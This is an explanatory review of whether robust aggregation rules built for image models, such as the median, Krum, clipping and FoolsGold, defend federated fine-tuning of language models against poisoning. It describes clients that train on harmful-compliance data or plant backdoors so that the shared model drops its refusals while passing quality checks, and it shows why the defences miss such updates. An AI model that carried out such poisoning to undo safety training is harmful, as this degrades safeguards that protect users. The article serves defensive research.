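# Do Byzantine-robust aggregators built for vision models protect federated fine-tuning of language models?

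## Federated instruction tuning and the harmful-data attack

Federated learning trains one model on data from many parties who do not want to hand it over. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google introduced the name in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). They had phones in mind, because people's photos and typed messages are useful for training but too private to collect in a data centre. Each phone (or, in later uses, each hospital or bank) is a client. It trains a copy of the shared model on its own data and sends back only the change in the weights. A central server combines the changes from many clients into the next version of the model.

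The server never receives the clients' training data, so it cannot check them for poisoned examples. It receives only numerical updates, whether a client is honest or not. From 2017 on, researchers proposed robust aggregators, which replace the average of the updates with a rule, such as the median of each weight, that limits how far a few bad updates can shift the result. They tested these rules mostly on image classifiers. Language models are a different case because the attacker may want a model that works well but also answers requests it should refuse.

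### One training round

Instruction tuning is the stage at which a language model learns to answer requests, from pairs of instructions and responses. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *OpenFedLLM*, set out a federated version and released code that later attack studies build on. A round has four steps:

1. The server picks some of the clients and sends them the current trainable weights.
2. Each of these clients starts from those weights and runs a fixed number of training steps on its own pairs.
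3. Each client sends back its update, the difference between the weights it ended with and the weights it received. (Some systems send the new weights themselves, which leads to the same average.)
4. The server averages the updates, adds the average to the shared weights and starts the next round.

The training in step 2 is ordinary fine-tuning. For an instruction $x$ and a response $y$ of $n$ tokens (word pieces), the client lowers the loss

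$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{j=1}^{n} \log p(y_j \mid x, y_{<j}; \theta),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights. The loss is small when the model gives high probability to each token of the response, given the instruction and the tokens before it. Nothing in the formula depends on whether the response is one the model ought to give, and that is all the opening a harmful-data attacker needs.

Averaging models works better when everyone starts from the same weights. McMahan and colleagues trained two small digit recognisers on separate data and averaged their weights. The averaged model was bad when the two had started from different random weights, but better than either original when they had started from the same ones.

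A language model has billions of weights, too many to send back and forth every round, so the attack studies mostly train with LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, froze the original weights and trained a small correction to them. For a weight matrix $W_0$ with $d$ rows and $k$ columns, the model uses

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r} BA,$$

where $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns, and the rank $r$ is a small number such as 8 or 32. The constant $\alpha$ sets the scale. $A$ starts with random numbers and $B$ with zeros, so training begins from exactly the original model. A square matrix with 4,096 rows has about 16.8 million entries, while its $A$ and $B$ at rank 32 have about 262,000 between them. The full set of $A$ and $B$ matrices is the adapter, and it is all that travels between clients and server.

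The standard rule for step 4 is federated averaging, or FedAvg. If $S_t$ is the set of clients in round $t$, $m_k$ the number of training pairs client $k$ holds, and $\Delta\theta_{k,t}$ its update, the new weights are

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \sum_{k \in S_t} \frac{m_k}{\sum_{j \in S_t} m_j}\, \Delta\theta_{k,t}.$$

FedAvg weights each client's update by the amount of data the client holds. It has no built-in defence, though *Loss Landscape Poisoning* (2026) describes it as the most widely deployed aggregation rule and the default in production systems.

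LoRA makes the average a little odd. The simplest server averages the $A$ matrices and the $B$ matrices separately, and as *PreLort* (2026) points out, the product of the averages is not the average of the products. With two clients of equal size, the server ends up with

$$\tfrac{1}{4}(B_1A_1 + B_1A_2 + B_2A_1 + B_2A_2),$$

and half of that consists of cross terms that neither client trained. A malicious client's $A$ therefore also multiplies an honest client's $B$. It also means that an aggregator which compares the entries of $A$ and $B$ is not directly comparing the changes that clients make to the model's behaviour.

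The weight malicious clients get in a round depends on which clients take part. *Emerging Safety Attack and Defense in Federated Instruction Tuning* (Ye, Chai and colleagues, 2025) simulates ten clients, three of them malicious, each with 500 training pairs, and draws three clients at random for every round. Of the 120 possible draws, 22 contain two or three malicious clients, so malicious clients outnumber honest ones in about 18% of rounds. This is a problem for any aggregation rule that relies on an honest majority. *PEFT-as-an-Attack! Jailbreaking Language Models during Federated Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (Li, Ngai and colleagues, 2024) avoids it by including all 15 clients in every round when testing robust aggregators, so the three malicious ones always make up a fifth.

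### What the malicious clients teach

Ye and colleagues sort training pairs into three kinds. Normal pairs combine an ordinary request with a helpful answer, aligned pairs combine a harmful request with a harmless answer, typically a refusal, and unaligned pairs combine a harmful request with an answer that complies. In their ideal system, every client holds only normal and aligned pairs.

In the harmful-data attack, a malicious client fills its dataset with unaligned pairs but otherwise behaves like any other client. It takes the server's adapter, trains it with the same loss for the same number of steps and reports the true result. The data are easy to obtain because public safety datasets include examples that human annotators have marked as unsafe, and an attacker can also generate new ones with another language model. The attacker wants the shared model to comply with harmful requests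 but behave normally otherwise, so that ordinary quality checks don't detect the attack.

The classic attack on image classifiers looks quite different to the server. Tolpegin, Truex and colleagues (2020), in *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems*, studied label flipping on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. Their malicious clients relabelled all their airplanes as birds, or all their dogs as cats. Honest clients labelled airplanes correctly, so the two groups trained the model on conflicting labels for the same kind of picture. The server can look for this conflict in the weights that feed the "airplane" output. When Tolpegin and colleagues projected those weights from each update onto two dimensions, the malicious updates formed a visibly separate cluster, even when only 2% of the participants were malicious.

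Two features of that experiment helped the server a good deal. The honest clients drew their images at random from one pool, so their updates resembled one another. The attack also targeted a class with its own output, where the server can look for signs of the attack, and a server that does not know the class can try all ten outputs. A language model's outputs are tokens, and no single token represents complying with a harmful request.

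Ye and colleagues give a more basic reason to doubt that these aggregators will work. An honest client that trains the model to explain a recipe and a malicious client that trains it to explain something dangerous both teach it to answer directly and in detail. If that shared behavior accounts for most of each update, the updates point in similar directions, and a rule that compares them has little basis for telling them apart.

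The argument holds best when honest clients have mostly normal pairs. Aligned pairs conflict with unaligned ones because they train refusal on the same sort of request, so an honest client with many aligned pairs would send an update that opposes the attacker's, much as in the airplane case. How hard the attack is to detect therefore depends on the honest clients' data, and can only be determined by measuring it.

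### Crafted updates, bad data and backdoors

Studies of malicious clients mix several threats, and a defence can do well against one and badly against another.

The most powerful attacker is the Byzantine client, which can send any values as its update. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) calls such attacks model poisoning, in which the adversary manipulates the update directly without needing to alter data or labels. A Byzantine client can enlarge its update, reverse it, or compute one that stays just within a given defence's limits.

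The harmful-data attacker has much less freedom because data poisoning limits its update to whatever normal training produces from harmful examples. In Li and colleagues' threat model, malicious clients choose their own data but must follow the training protocol and cannot alter the frozen base model. The model also assumes that most clients are honest.

"Backdoor" describes an attacker's goal, which is to make the model misbehave only when the input contains a trigger. The trigger can be a particular phrase in a text or, as *Partner in Crime* (2024) describes, a pattern attached to an image. An attacker can plant a backdoor with bad data or with a crafted update.

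Evidence about one of these threats applies only partly to the others. A rule that limits how far any possible update can move the combined update from the honest one also limits updates that come from harmful data, but even a small shift may be enough to undo a model's refusals. A defense's success against harmful data is weak evidence that it would stop an attacker who writes the update by hand. Backdoor results need to be interpreted separately, because a test without the trigger shows nothing wrong, whereas a successful harmful-data attack shows up as soon as somebody asks the model a harmful question.

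### The scores, and what counts as protection

Researchers measure safety by giving the finished model harmful requests and scoring its responses. The requests usually come from AdvBench, which was introduced in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023) and includes 500 harmful instructions. Ye and colleagues report two safety rates on AdvBench, both from 0 to 100 with higher being safer, and a score from a reward model trained on human preferences.

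The Rule score is the share of responses that contain a stock refusal phrase, as found by a text search. It takes little compute but is crude, since a response that apologises and then complies can count as safe, and a rambling non-answer with no apology can count as unsafe. The MD-Judge score comes from a classifier that takes the request and the response together as input. In *SALAD-Bench*, Li, Dong and colleagues (2024) built this classifier by fine-tuning Mistral-7B, an open language model, on question-and-answer pairs with safety labels, including pairs where the question contains a jailbreak attempt.

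The two scores can differ widely, so a defence that looks respectable on Rule may look poor on MD-Judge. LMSYS-Chat and WildChat are both collections of real chats between users and language models. With no malicious clients, the model of Ye and colleagues scores 82.88 on Rule and 66.15 on MD-Judge when the clients hold LMSYS-Chat conversations, and 79.04 and 43.27 when they hold WildChat conversations.

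In their federated study, Li, Ngai and colleagues instead report the attack success rate, the share of responses that an OpenAI model judges harmful, so lower is safer. They caution that these judgments are only approximate. In a backdoor study, the attack success rate is measured only on prompts that contain the trigger. An attack success rate of 20% would match a safety rate of 80% if the same judge had produced both, but the judges differ, so comparisons within one study are much more reliable than comparisons between studies.

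The common measure of usefulness is MT-1, the first-turn score on MT-Bench, a set of questions with follow-ups. A strong language model grades the answers on a scale up to ten, so these scores, too, depend on the grader. *Safe-FedLLM* (Tao, Tian and colleagues, 2026) uses GPT-5-mini, and with no attack its model, Llama3.1-8B, scores 2.72 on one pairing of datasets, while the older Llama2-7B scores 4.19 in the LMSYS-Chat runs of Ye and colleagues. The training settings also differ, so the gap is very weak evidence of which model is more helpful. Li and colleagues measure usefulness by accuracy on medical exam questions and mathematics problems.

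A robust aggregator protects the model if it brings safety close to the level that the honest clients would have reached without an attacker, with little loss of usefulness. Both measures are needed, because a model that refuses everything scores perfectly on safety, and a useful model may be unsafe. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) notes that, for fine-tuning in general, good performance on the task cannot show that a model has kept its safety behaviour. It also notes that data that are not overtly harmful can weaken that behaviour. This is a good reason to compare with a run without attackers, because no aggregator can be expected to repair damage caused by honest clients' data.

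A small improvement over FedAvg is not protection either. A handy way to see this is to ask what share of the lost safety a defence wins back:

$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{S_{\text{defended}} - S_{\text{attacked}}}{S_{\text{no attack}} - S_{\text{attacked}}}.$$

If an attack lowers the safety rate from 80 to 40, an aggregation rule that brings it back up to 50 has recovered a quarter of the loss. That may be a real effect, but most of the damage remains.

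The studies also start from different models. Ye and colleagues start with the plain pre-trained Llama2-7B, which has to learn most of its refusals from the clients' data during the run, and the attack interferes with that learning. Li and colleagues start with models whose developers have already trained them to refuse, with attack success rates below 4% before the first round, so the attack has to undo that earlier training.

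### Where the studies disagree

Ye and colleagues argue that harmful updates are too similar to honest ones for rules that compare updates to distinguish them, so they prefer to repair the model after aggregation. Tao and colleagues argue that the updates differ enough for a linear classifier to separate them. In experiments by Li and colleagues, whether harmful updates can be distinguished depends on the aggregator and on the honest clients' training data.

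Ye and Tao could both be right. Tao and colleagues train their classifier beforehand on updates labelled "benign" or "malicious", whereas a median uses only the handful of unlabelled updates from the current round. Malicious updates can differ from benign ones, but the difference can be too small compared with the ordinary differences among honest clients for a rule like the median to act on it.

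## How the aggregators work and what they assume

Standard robust aggregators work without labelled examples of malicious updates, so each relies on an assumption about how malicious updates differ from honest ones. An aggregator may assume that they have extreme values in single weights, lie far from the other updates, are unusually long, or point in suspicious directions. When the assumption doesn't fit the attack, the aggregator lets malicious updates through and may reject honest ones too.

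In what follows, $n$ is the number of clients in a round, $f$ is the number of malicious clients the server prepares for, and $x_i$ is the update from client $i$. Zhang, Su and Sun (2022), in *Dim-Krum*, write many of the rules as weighted averages,

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i x_i, \qquad \sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i = 1,$$

which differ only in how they set the weights $p_i$. Plain averaging gives every client $1/n$, while a filter gives some clients zero.

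Fixed weights are fragile. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, prove that a single Byzantine client can make any fixed weighted average come out however it likes. If the attacker wants the plain average to equal $U$ and knows the other updates, it sends

$$x_n = nU - \sum_{i=1}^{n-1} x_i.$$

An attacker who writes an update directly, instead of producing it by training, often sends one that is very large or far from all the others, which a filter can try to detect. An attacker who trains normally on harmful data can't send an update of this kind. Much of the early work on robust aggregation was about attackers who write their updates directly.

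Zhang and colleagues note that the early tests were mostly on images. The tests also included a spam filter, a classifier for product reviews and a small network that predicted the next character in Shakespeare, but no model that follows instructions.

### Single weights: the median and the trimmed mean

The simplest rules treat each trainable weight separately. For the coordinate-wise median, the server takes the middle of the $n$ values that the clients propose for each weight. The middle values can come from different clients, so the combined update usually matches none of the updates the clients sent.

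For the coordinate-wise trimmed mean, the server drops the largest and smallest values and averages what is left. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, define it for weight $k$ as

$$g_k = \frac{1}{(1-2\beta)n} \sum_{v \in U_k} v,$$

where $U_k$ is the set of values that remain after the server removes a fraction $\beta$ from each end. The trimmed mean needs a guess about the attack, since $\beta$ must be at least the malicious share of clients. If the server sets it too high, it discards useful honest values. The median needs no such guess.

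If malicious clients are a minority, the median of each weight lies between the lowest and highest honest values. An attacker can push it towards one end of that range but not past it, so the protection is strong when the honest values are close together and weak when they are spread out. Yin and colleagues assume that every honest client's data are independent draws from the same distribution, which means the values get closer together as clients hold more data. For the median, they also assume that the values are not too skewed, because the median of a skewed set differs from its mean even without an attack.

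Their experiments used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The malicious clients replaced every label $y$ with $9-y$, so a 0 became a 9, and then trained normally. Yin and colleagues stress that the resulting updates had moderate values. The table gives test accuracy in percent.

| Model | Malicious clients | Average, no attack | Average, attacked | Median | Trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
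| Logistic regression | 2 of 40 | 88.0 | 76.8 | 87.2 | 86.9 |
| Convolutional network | 1 of 10 | 94.3 | 77.3 | 87.4 | 90.7 |

The median recovered 93% of the lost accuracy in the simpler model but only 59% in the convolutional network, where the trimmed mean recovered 79%.

In this attack, as in the harmful-data attack, malicious clients follow the training protocol but use bad examples, so following the protocol is not enough to get past a median. But the experiment favoured the defence. As in the airplane attack of Tolpegin and colleagues, the honest clients were alike and the false labels contradicted their labels. Each client also sent a single gradient (the direction in which a small step changes the loss fastest) per round. In federated instruction tuning, each client takes many steps before it reports, so honest clients' updates can differ more.

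### Distance: Krum, the geometric median and DnC

Krum treats each update as one point in a space with one dimension per trainable weight. Blanchard and colleagues show that two colluding clients can defeat the more obvious rule of picking the update closest to all the others. One client sends an update so remote that it moves the centre of the group far away, and the other sends an update at the new centre, which the rule then selects.

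Krum avoids this by ignoring remote updates. It gives each update a score,

$$s(i) = \sum_{j \in N_i} \lVert x_i - x_j \rVert^2,$$

where $N_i$ contains the $n-f-2$ updates nearest to $x_i$. The server applies the update with the lowest score and discards the rest. A remote update has no effect on the scores of a well-packed group, because it is nobody's near neighbour.

Krum's proof requires $2f+2<n$, so with ten clients in a round, Krum can allow for at most three malicious ones. The experiments of Li and colleagues, with 15 clients and three attackers, satisfy this condition, and each score is the sum of ten distances. A server that draws only three clients per round, as in the experiments of Ye and colleagues, can't satisfy it with even one attacker. The number of neighbours to sum over would be $3-1-2=0$, so every update would score zero. An implementation can still produce a result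 by setting $f$ to zero or changing the number of neighbours, but Krum's guarantee would not cover it.

Krum has a second condition that users mention less often. Blanchard and colleagues assume that honest updates are independent, identically distributed and correct on average, and that their scatter is small compared with the true gradient $g$:

$$\eta(n,f)\,\sqrt{d}\,\sigma < \lVert g \rVert.$$

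Here $\sqrt{d}\,\sigma$ is the typical (root-mean-square) distance between an honest update and $g$, and $\eta$ is a number that depends on $n$ and $f$. For 15 clients and three attackers, the formula gives $\eta \approx 7.8$, so the typical distance between an honest update and the gradient must be less than about 13% of the gradient's length. The guarantee therefore requires honest updates to be nearly the same. Krum may still work when this condition fails, since the condition is sufficient and nobody has shown it to be necessary. The condition also gets harder to meet as training goes on, because the gradient shrinks near a good solution while the scatter among honest updates may not.

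Krum uses only one client's update, which wastes the other clients' work. Multi-Krum selects several updates and averages them. Blanchard and colleagues first did this by running Krum repeatedly, removing the selected update after each run. The usual version computes the scores once and averages the $m$ updates with the lowest scores, often with $m=n-f$.

In a later version of the work, for NIPS 2017, Blanchard and colleagues tested the rules on MNIST and on Spambase, a set of 4,601 emails. The published reviews were mixed. One reviewer observed that Krum performed far worse than averaging when nobody attacked, and became useful only when a third of the machines were Byzantine. Another objected to setting $m=n-f$, because a server would not normally know $f$, the number of attackers.

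Papers that report results for "Krum" don't all run the same rule, which makes their results harder to compare:

- *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) sums over the $n-f$ nearest updates, counting the update itself, and relaxes the condition to $f<n/2$.
- *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) makes a similar change to Multi-Krum.
- Zhang and colleagues use the nearest $\lceil (n+1)/2 \rceil$ updates, again counting the update itself, and don't square the distances. Their own rule, Dim-Krum, measures distance on only a small part of the weights.

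Krum and Multi-Krum are easy to deploy because Flower, an open-source framework for federated learning, implements Krum as a special case of Multi-Krum (*Source code for flwr.serverapp.strategy.krum*). *Byzantine Machine Learning* (2026) revisits the robustness of Multi-Krum.

The geometric median also uses distances between whole updates, but it need not discard anyone. It is the point $z$ that minimises

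$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \alpha_i \lVert z - x_i \rVert,$$

where $\alpha_i$ is client $i$'s share of the data. The ordinary average minimises the sum of squared distances, so a remote update pulls on it in proportion to its distance. Without the square, every client of equal weight pulls equally hard, however far away it is.

*Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning* (Pillutla, Kakade and Harchaoui, 2019) computes the geometric median by repeated averaging. The server starts from a guess, weights each client's update by $\alpha_i$ divided by the update's distance from the guess, takes the weighted average as the new guess, and repeats. In practice three passes were enough. Since each pass is only a weighted average, the method works with secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that shows the server only the combined update. Median, Krum and FoolsGold, in their usual forms, need the individual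 updates, so a server that uses them gives up some of the clients' privacy.

The geometric median tolerates malicious clients with up to half of the total weight. Each client's weight comes from its data size, so this protection depends on whether the server can trust the sizes that clients report. Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh (2018) note in *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* that an attacker can inflate its data size by generating more examples or copying the ones it has.

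Pillutla and colleagues prove convergence for least-squares models, assuming that all clients have the same data distribution. Their experiments used EMNIST (handwritten letters and digits, one writer per client) and Shakespeare's plays (one role per client). Corrupted clients either trained on bad data (photographic negatives of the EMNIST images, or reversed text) or sent updates designed to reverse the average.

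The geometric median kept its accuracy against the crafted updates, while plain averaging diverged in almost every case. Against bad data, the geometric median helped a linear model but did about as well as plain averaging on the convolutional network and the language network. The bad data were crude and unlike harmful instructions, but these results are early evidence that a good result against crafted updates may not carry over to data poisoning.

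DnC, short for divide-and-conquer, looks for the direction in which the updates disagree most. Li and colleagues count it among the more advanced aggregators. The server

1. picks a random subset of the weights and subtracts the average update from every update,
2. finds the single direction along which the results vary most (the top singular vector),
3. scores each client by the square of its position along that direction, and
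4. removes the clients with the highest scores.

It repeats this with other random subsets of the weights and averages the updates from clients it keeps every time. It uses subsets because analyzing all the millions of weights would be slow. The original tests mostly used image classification datasets such as CIFAR-10, with crafted updates meant to ruin accuracy.

DnC assumes that the attack causes the largest difference between updates in a round. This is plausible when attackers coordinate a large push in one direction. But if one honest client has medical questions and another has computer code, the largest difference may well be between subjects, and DnC would give the high scores to the clients whose updates differ most along that line. DnC also needs a rough estimate of how many updates to remove.

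### Length: norm clipping

Norm clipping, or norm bounding, sets a limit $c$ on the length of an update. The server replaces each update with

$$x_i \cdot \min\left(1, \frac{c}{\lVert x_i \rVert}\right)$$

and then averages as usual. Updates longer than $c$ shrink to length $c$ and keep their direction, and shorter ones pass unchanged. With equal weights, $f$ malicious clients together contribute at most $fc/n$ to the average, whatever they send.

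Clipping works well against an attacker who magnifies its update to outweigh everyone else's. It does not require honest clients' updates to point in similar directions, so it tolerates diverse data better than Krum or the median. But it only helps if the malicious updates are longer than the limit. An attacker who trains on harmful data for the same number of steps and at the same learning rate as honest clients may well send an update of normal length, which clipping would leave unchanged. Clipping also limits the updates in each round but not their total over many rounds. If few honest clients train on refusals, little may cancel the small shifts in the harmful direction, and they can add up.

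Researchers first tried clipping against backdoors. *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (Sun, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) tested it on EMNIST and, unlike earlier studies, let honest clients hold correctly labelled examples of the cases under attack. Clipping made the attacks less effective without harming overall performance. So did "weak differential privacy", which adds a little random noise after clipping. Differential privacy is a formal limit on what a model reveals about any one person's data, but the noise here is too small to offer meaningful privacy.

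*Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (2020) repeats the EMNIST test. Without a defence, the model gave the attacker's answer in about 88% of backdoor cases after 300 rounds. Clipping to a length of 5 and adding noise cut this to 16%, with almost no loss on the main task. In the paper's text experiments, three backdoors in a model trained on Reddit comments still worked about 60% to 70% of the time after clipping to a length of 10. On Sentiment140, a set of tweets labelled by mood, the backdoor success rate was about 43% with clipping to a length of 15, or 35% with added noise.

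A limit on update length that suits one model can be far too loose or too tight for another, so a limit tuned on EMNIST is a poor guide to the right one for a LoRA adapter. Newer rules instead set the limit to the median length of the updates received.

### Similarity: FoolsGold, ClippedClustering and FLAME

Rules in this group compare the directions of updates. Cosine similarity is 1 when two updates point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. An attacker can't change it by making an update longer or shorter.

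FoolsGold, the defence that Fung and colleagues propose, gives less weight to updates that have close neighbours, which are the updates Krum favours. It is designed to counter sybils, multiple false clients controlled by one attacker. Because sybils share a goal, Fung and colleagues expect their updates to resemble each other more than honest updates do.

The server adds up each client's updates over all past rounds, since single rounds are noisy, and computes the cosine similarity $cs_{ij}$ between every pair of totals. It reduces the similarity for a client that merely resembles a member of a much tighter group, to avoid punishing bystanders. Each client then gets the weight

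$$\alpha_i = 1 - \max_j cs_{ij}.$$

The server divides all the weights by the largest one, so at least one client always keeps its full influence. A final step stretches the differences by replacing $\alpha_i$ with

$$\kappa\left(\ln\frac{\alpha_i}{1-\alpha_i} + 0.5\right)$$

and cutting the result off at 0 and 1. At $\kappa=1$, the setting in most of the experiments, a client with a weight below about 0.38 before this step loses all influence, while one above about 0.62 keeps all of it. The step is close to a yes-or-no decision.

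Fung and colleagues tested FoolsGold on MNIST, VGGFace2 faces, network intrusion records and Amazon reviews. In their opening example, ten honest clients each held images of one digit, and the attackers held 1s labelled as 7s. One attacker caused the model to classify 35.9% of 1s as 7s, and two attackers raised this to 96.2%, because only one honest client had any correctly labelled 1s. With FoolsGold in place, even an attack by 990 sybils against ten honest clients failed. No other rule described here would be expected to withstand such a high ratio of attackers to honest clients.

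FoolsGold did worst against a single attacker, because there were no other attackers' updates for that attacker's to resemble. Fung and colleagues therefore recommend combining it with a rule such as Multi-Krum. In their comparison, however, Multi-Krum removed honest clients when those clients held different digits, because their updates were far apart while the sybils' were close together. It did so even though the researchers had set its attacker count to the exact number.

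FoolsGold's performance on chat data is hard to predict. Malicious clients with samples from one harmful dataset should send similar updates, as the rule requires, but honest clients with samples from one collection of ordinary chats may send updates that are just as similar. On digits and faces, attacks succeeded less than 1% of the time even when every honest client held the same mix of classes. For the neural networks, however, Fung and colleagues compared only the updates to the final layer, where each output belongs to one class. A typical LoRA adapter has no such layer, so the server would have to compare all of $A$ and $B$, including everything that honest and malicious clients learn in common.

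ClippedClustering and FLAME both compare updates by similarity and limit their length, and both assume an honest majority. In ClippedClustering, the server clips each update to the median length of all the updates received so far. It then sorts the clients into two groups by cosine similarity and averages the larger group. It always makes two groups, even when nobody is attacking, so it will sometimes leave out honest clients with unusual data. If the clients divide mainly by subject or language, the malicious clients may end up in the larger group.

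FLAME uses a clustering method that requires the accepted group to contain more than half of the clients, and it rejects the rest as outliers. The number of rejected clients therefore isn't fixed in advance and can be zero. The server clips the accepted updates to the median length, averages them and adds random noise. The noise must be large enough to remove what remains of a backdoor but small enough to preserve the model's useful behaviour. FLAME was designed to stop backdoors and was tested on image classification, next-word prediction and network intrusion detection. ClippedClustering, like DnC, was first tested against crafted updates on image classifiers.

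### Seven clients and one weight

A small example shows the role of honest diversity. Suppose seven clients with equal amounts of data each propose a change to one weight, and two of them are malicious and propose 0.7 and 0.8. The server knows there are two attackers, so it trims two values from each end for the trimmed mean and sets $f=2$ for Krum. Krum's condition holds, since $2\cdot 2+2=6$ is less than 7, and each client's score is the sum of the three smallest squared distances from its proposal to the others.

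In one case the honest clients are similar and propose −0.1, 0, 0, 0 and 0.1. In the other they are diverse and propose −0.6, −0.2, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. The best a server could do is recover the mean of the honest clients' values.

| | Similar honest clients | Diverse honest clients |
|---|---|---|
| Honest mean (the target) | 0 | 0.14 |
| Mean of all seven | 0.21 | 0.31 |
| Median | 0 | 0.5 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.03 | 0.47 |
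| Krum | 0 | 0.7 (malicious) |
| Multi-Krum, five kept | 0 | 0.6 |

When the honest clients are similar, every robust rule beats averaging. The honest values form a tight group far from the malicious ones, so Multi-Krum, which selects the clients with the lowest Krum scores, keeps exactly the five honest clients. An honest value of zero has a score of 0.01, while the lower of the two malicious scores is 0.86.

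With diverse honest clients, every robust rule in the table does worse than averaging. The malicious values are no longer extreme, because an honest client also proposes 0.8, and together with that client's value they form the tightest group in the round. The malicious 0.7 gets a Krum score of $0.1^2+0.1^2+0.2^2=0.06$, while each 0.8 scores 0.10 and the honest 0.5 scores 0.22. Multi-Krum discards −0.6 and −0.2, the honest values that would have lowered the average. DnC would remove the same two if it treated this weight as the whole update.

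Small changes in the definition of Krum change the result in this example. If the distances are not squared, the 0.7 and both 0.8s tie with a score of 0.4. In the version from *Fixing by Mixing*, which counts one more neighbour, the malicious 0.7 ties with the honest 0.5 at 0.31.

In this example, if the server clips every value to between -0.5 and 0.5, the average is 0.14 with similar clients and 0.21 with diverse ones. Clipping is less effective than the median when clients are similar, but when they are diverse, its average is closer to the honest mean than any result in the table.

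The numbers are invented, so they show only that robust rules can do worse than averaging, not how often they do. A real adapter has many thousands or millions of weights, and Krum adds up distances over all of them, so a malicious update that is close to the honest ones on one weight may still be far from them overall.

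## What theory guarantees when honest clients differ

Krum selected a malicious client's value in the seven-client example when the honest clients were diverse. This does not contradict the theorems about Krum, which limit how far the combined update can be from the honest average, because that limit grows with the spread of the honest updates.

### The definition of robustness

*Fixing by Mixing* gives a definition that fits most of the standard rules. A rule $F$ is $(f,\kappa)$-robust if, for any $n$ updates and any group $S$ of $n-f$ of them,

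$$\lVert F(x_1,\dots,x_n)-\bar{x}_S\rVert^2 \le \kappa \cdot \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i\in S}\lVert x_i-\bar{x}_S\rVert^2,$$

where $\bar{x}_S$ is the group's average. The left side is the squared error and the right side is $\kappa$ times the group's variance. The inequality has to hold for every group because the server doesn't know which clients are honest. A smaller $\kappa$ is better. (It is unrelated to the $\kappa$ in FoolsGold.)

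The table omits constant factors, so it shows how the coefficients grow with $f$ but not which rule is best. The last column uses Li and colleagues' setup of 15 clients and three attackers.

| Rule | $\kappa$, up to a constant | 3 of 15 malicious |
|---|---|---|
| Krum | $1+\frac{f}{n-2f}$ | 1.33 |
| Median, geometric median | $\left(1+\frac{f}{n-2f}\right)^2$ | 1.78 |
| Trimmed mean | $\frac{f}{n-2f}\left(1+\frac{f}{n-2f}\right)$ | 0.44 |
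| Smallest possible | $\frac{f}{n-2f}$ | 0.33 |

With no attackers, the trimmed mean's coefficient drops to zero, but Krum's and the median's stay at one. Krum still applies a single client's update, which can be far from the average even when all clients are honest.

In the seven-client example, the honest values have a variance of 0.004 when the clients are similar and 0.246 when they are diverse. If the constant factor in Krum's guarantee were 1, the guarantee would allow an error of up to 0.08 for the similar clients and 0.64 for the diverse ones. Krum's actual error for the diverse clients was 0.56.

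The same coefficient limits the result of training. Suppose the variance of the honest clients' gradients is never more than $G^2$, the usual measure of heterogeneity. *Fixing by Mixing* proves that gradient descent with a robust rule finds, within $T$ rounds, a model at which

$$\lVert \nabla \mathcal{L}_H \rVert^2 \le 4\kappa G^2 + \frac{C}{T}.$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_H$ is the honest clients' average loss, and $C$ depends on the starting point and on how smooth the loss is. More rounds shrink the second term but not the first.

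### Why no rule can remove the error

Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, prove that some error of this kind is unavoidable. For any training algorithm there are honest clients and attackers for which the squared gradient at the end is at least of order

$$\frac{f}{n}\,G^2.$$

A client with an unusual update may be an attacker or may just have unusual data, and its update doesn't show which.

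A small case makes this exact. Suppose 15 clients each propose a change to one weight. Twelve propose 0 and three propose $z$, and the server knows that three of the 15 are malicious. There are two possibilities:

- The three unusual clients are the attackers. The honest clients then agree perfectly, their variance is zero, and a robust rule must return exactly 0.
- The three unusual clients are honest, and three of the clients that proposed 0 are attackers. The honest average is then $3z/12 = z/4$.

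The server receives the same 15 numbers in both cases, so it has to return 0 both times. In the second case, its squared error is $z^2/16$ and the honest variance is $3z^2/16$. Their ratio is one third, the smallest possible coefficient in the table. Longer training doesn't help if the same ambiguity recurs every round.

In federated instruction tuning, the three unusual clients could be the only ones with refusal examples. A rule that reliably ignored them would discard the data that keeps the model safe. The proof assumes the server has only the updates, so it doesn't cover a server that can also test the model on a trusted set of harmful requests.

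Standard robust aggregation rules can fail even without an attacker. Karimireddy and colleagues trained a digit classifier with 20 honest clients that held different digits, some much rarer than others. Plain averaging reached 98.75% accuracy, while Krum reached 89.90%, the geometric median 82.60% and the median 80.36%. The models trained with the robust rules had learned only the two or three most common digits.

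In a second experiment, five of 25 clients were malicious and copied one honest client's update. No filter can single out such a copy, because it is identical to an honest update. With diverse clients, averaging scored 92.73%, the median 64.27% and Krum 37.33%.

The proposed remedy, bucketing, puts the updates into small random groups, averages each group and gives the averages to the robust rule. The averages differ less than the individual updates, but one attacker contaminates its whole group. In the copying experiment, groups of two raised the median to 78.60% and Krum to 53.15%, both still below plain averaging.

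*Fixing by Mixing* instead replaces each update with the average of its $n-f$ nearest updates, itself included, before applying the rule. This lowers the coefficient to at most

$$\frac{8f}{n-f}(\kappa+1),$$

which is of the best possible order when attackers are rare. With three attackers among 15 clients it equals $2(\kappa+1)$, which is worse than the $\kappa$ the rule started with. The results were much better than this bound suggests. With four of 17 clients flipping digit labels and very diverse honest data, mixing raised Krum from 12.76% to 93.07% accuracy and the median from 33.34% to 93.42%.

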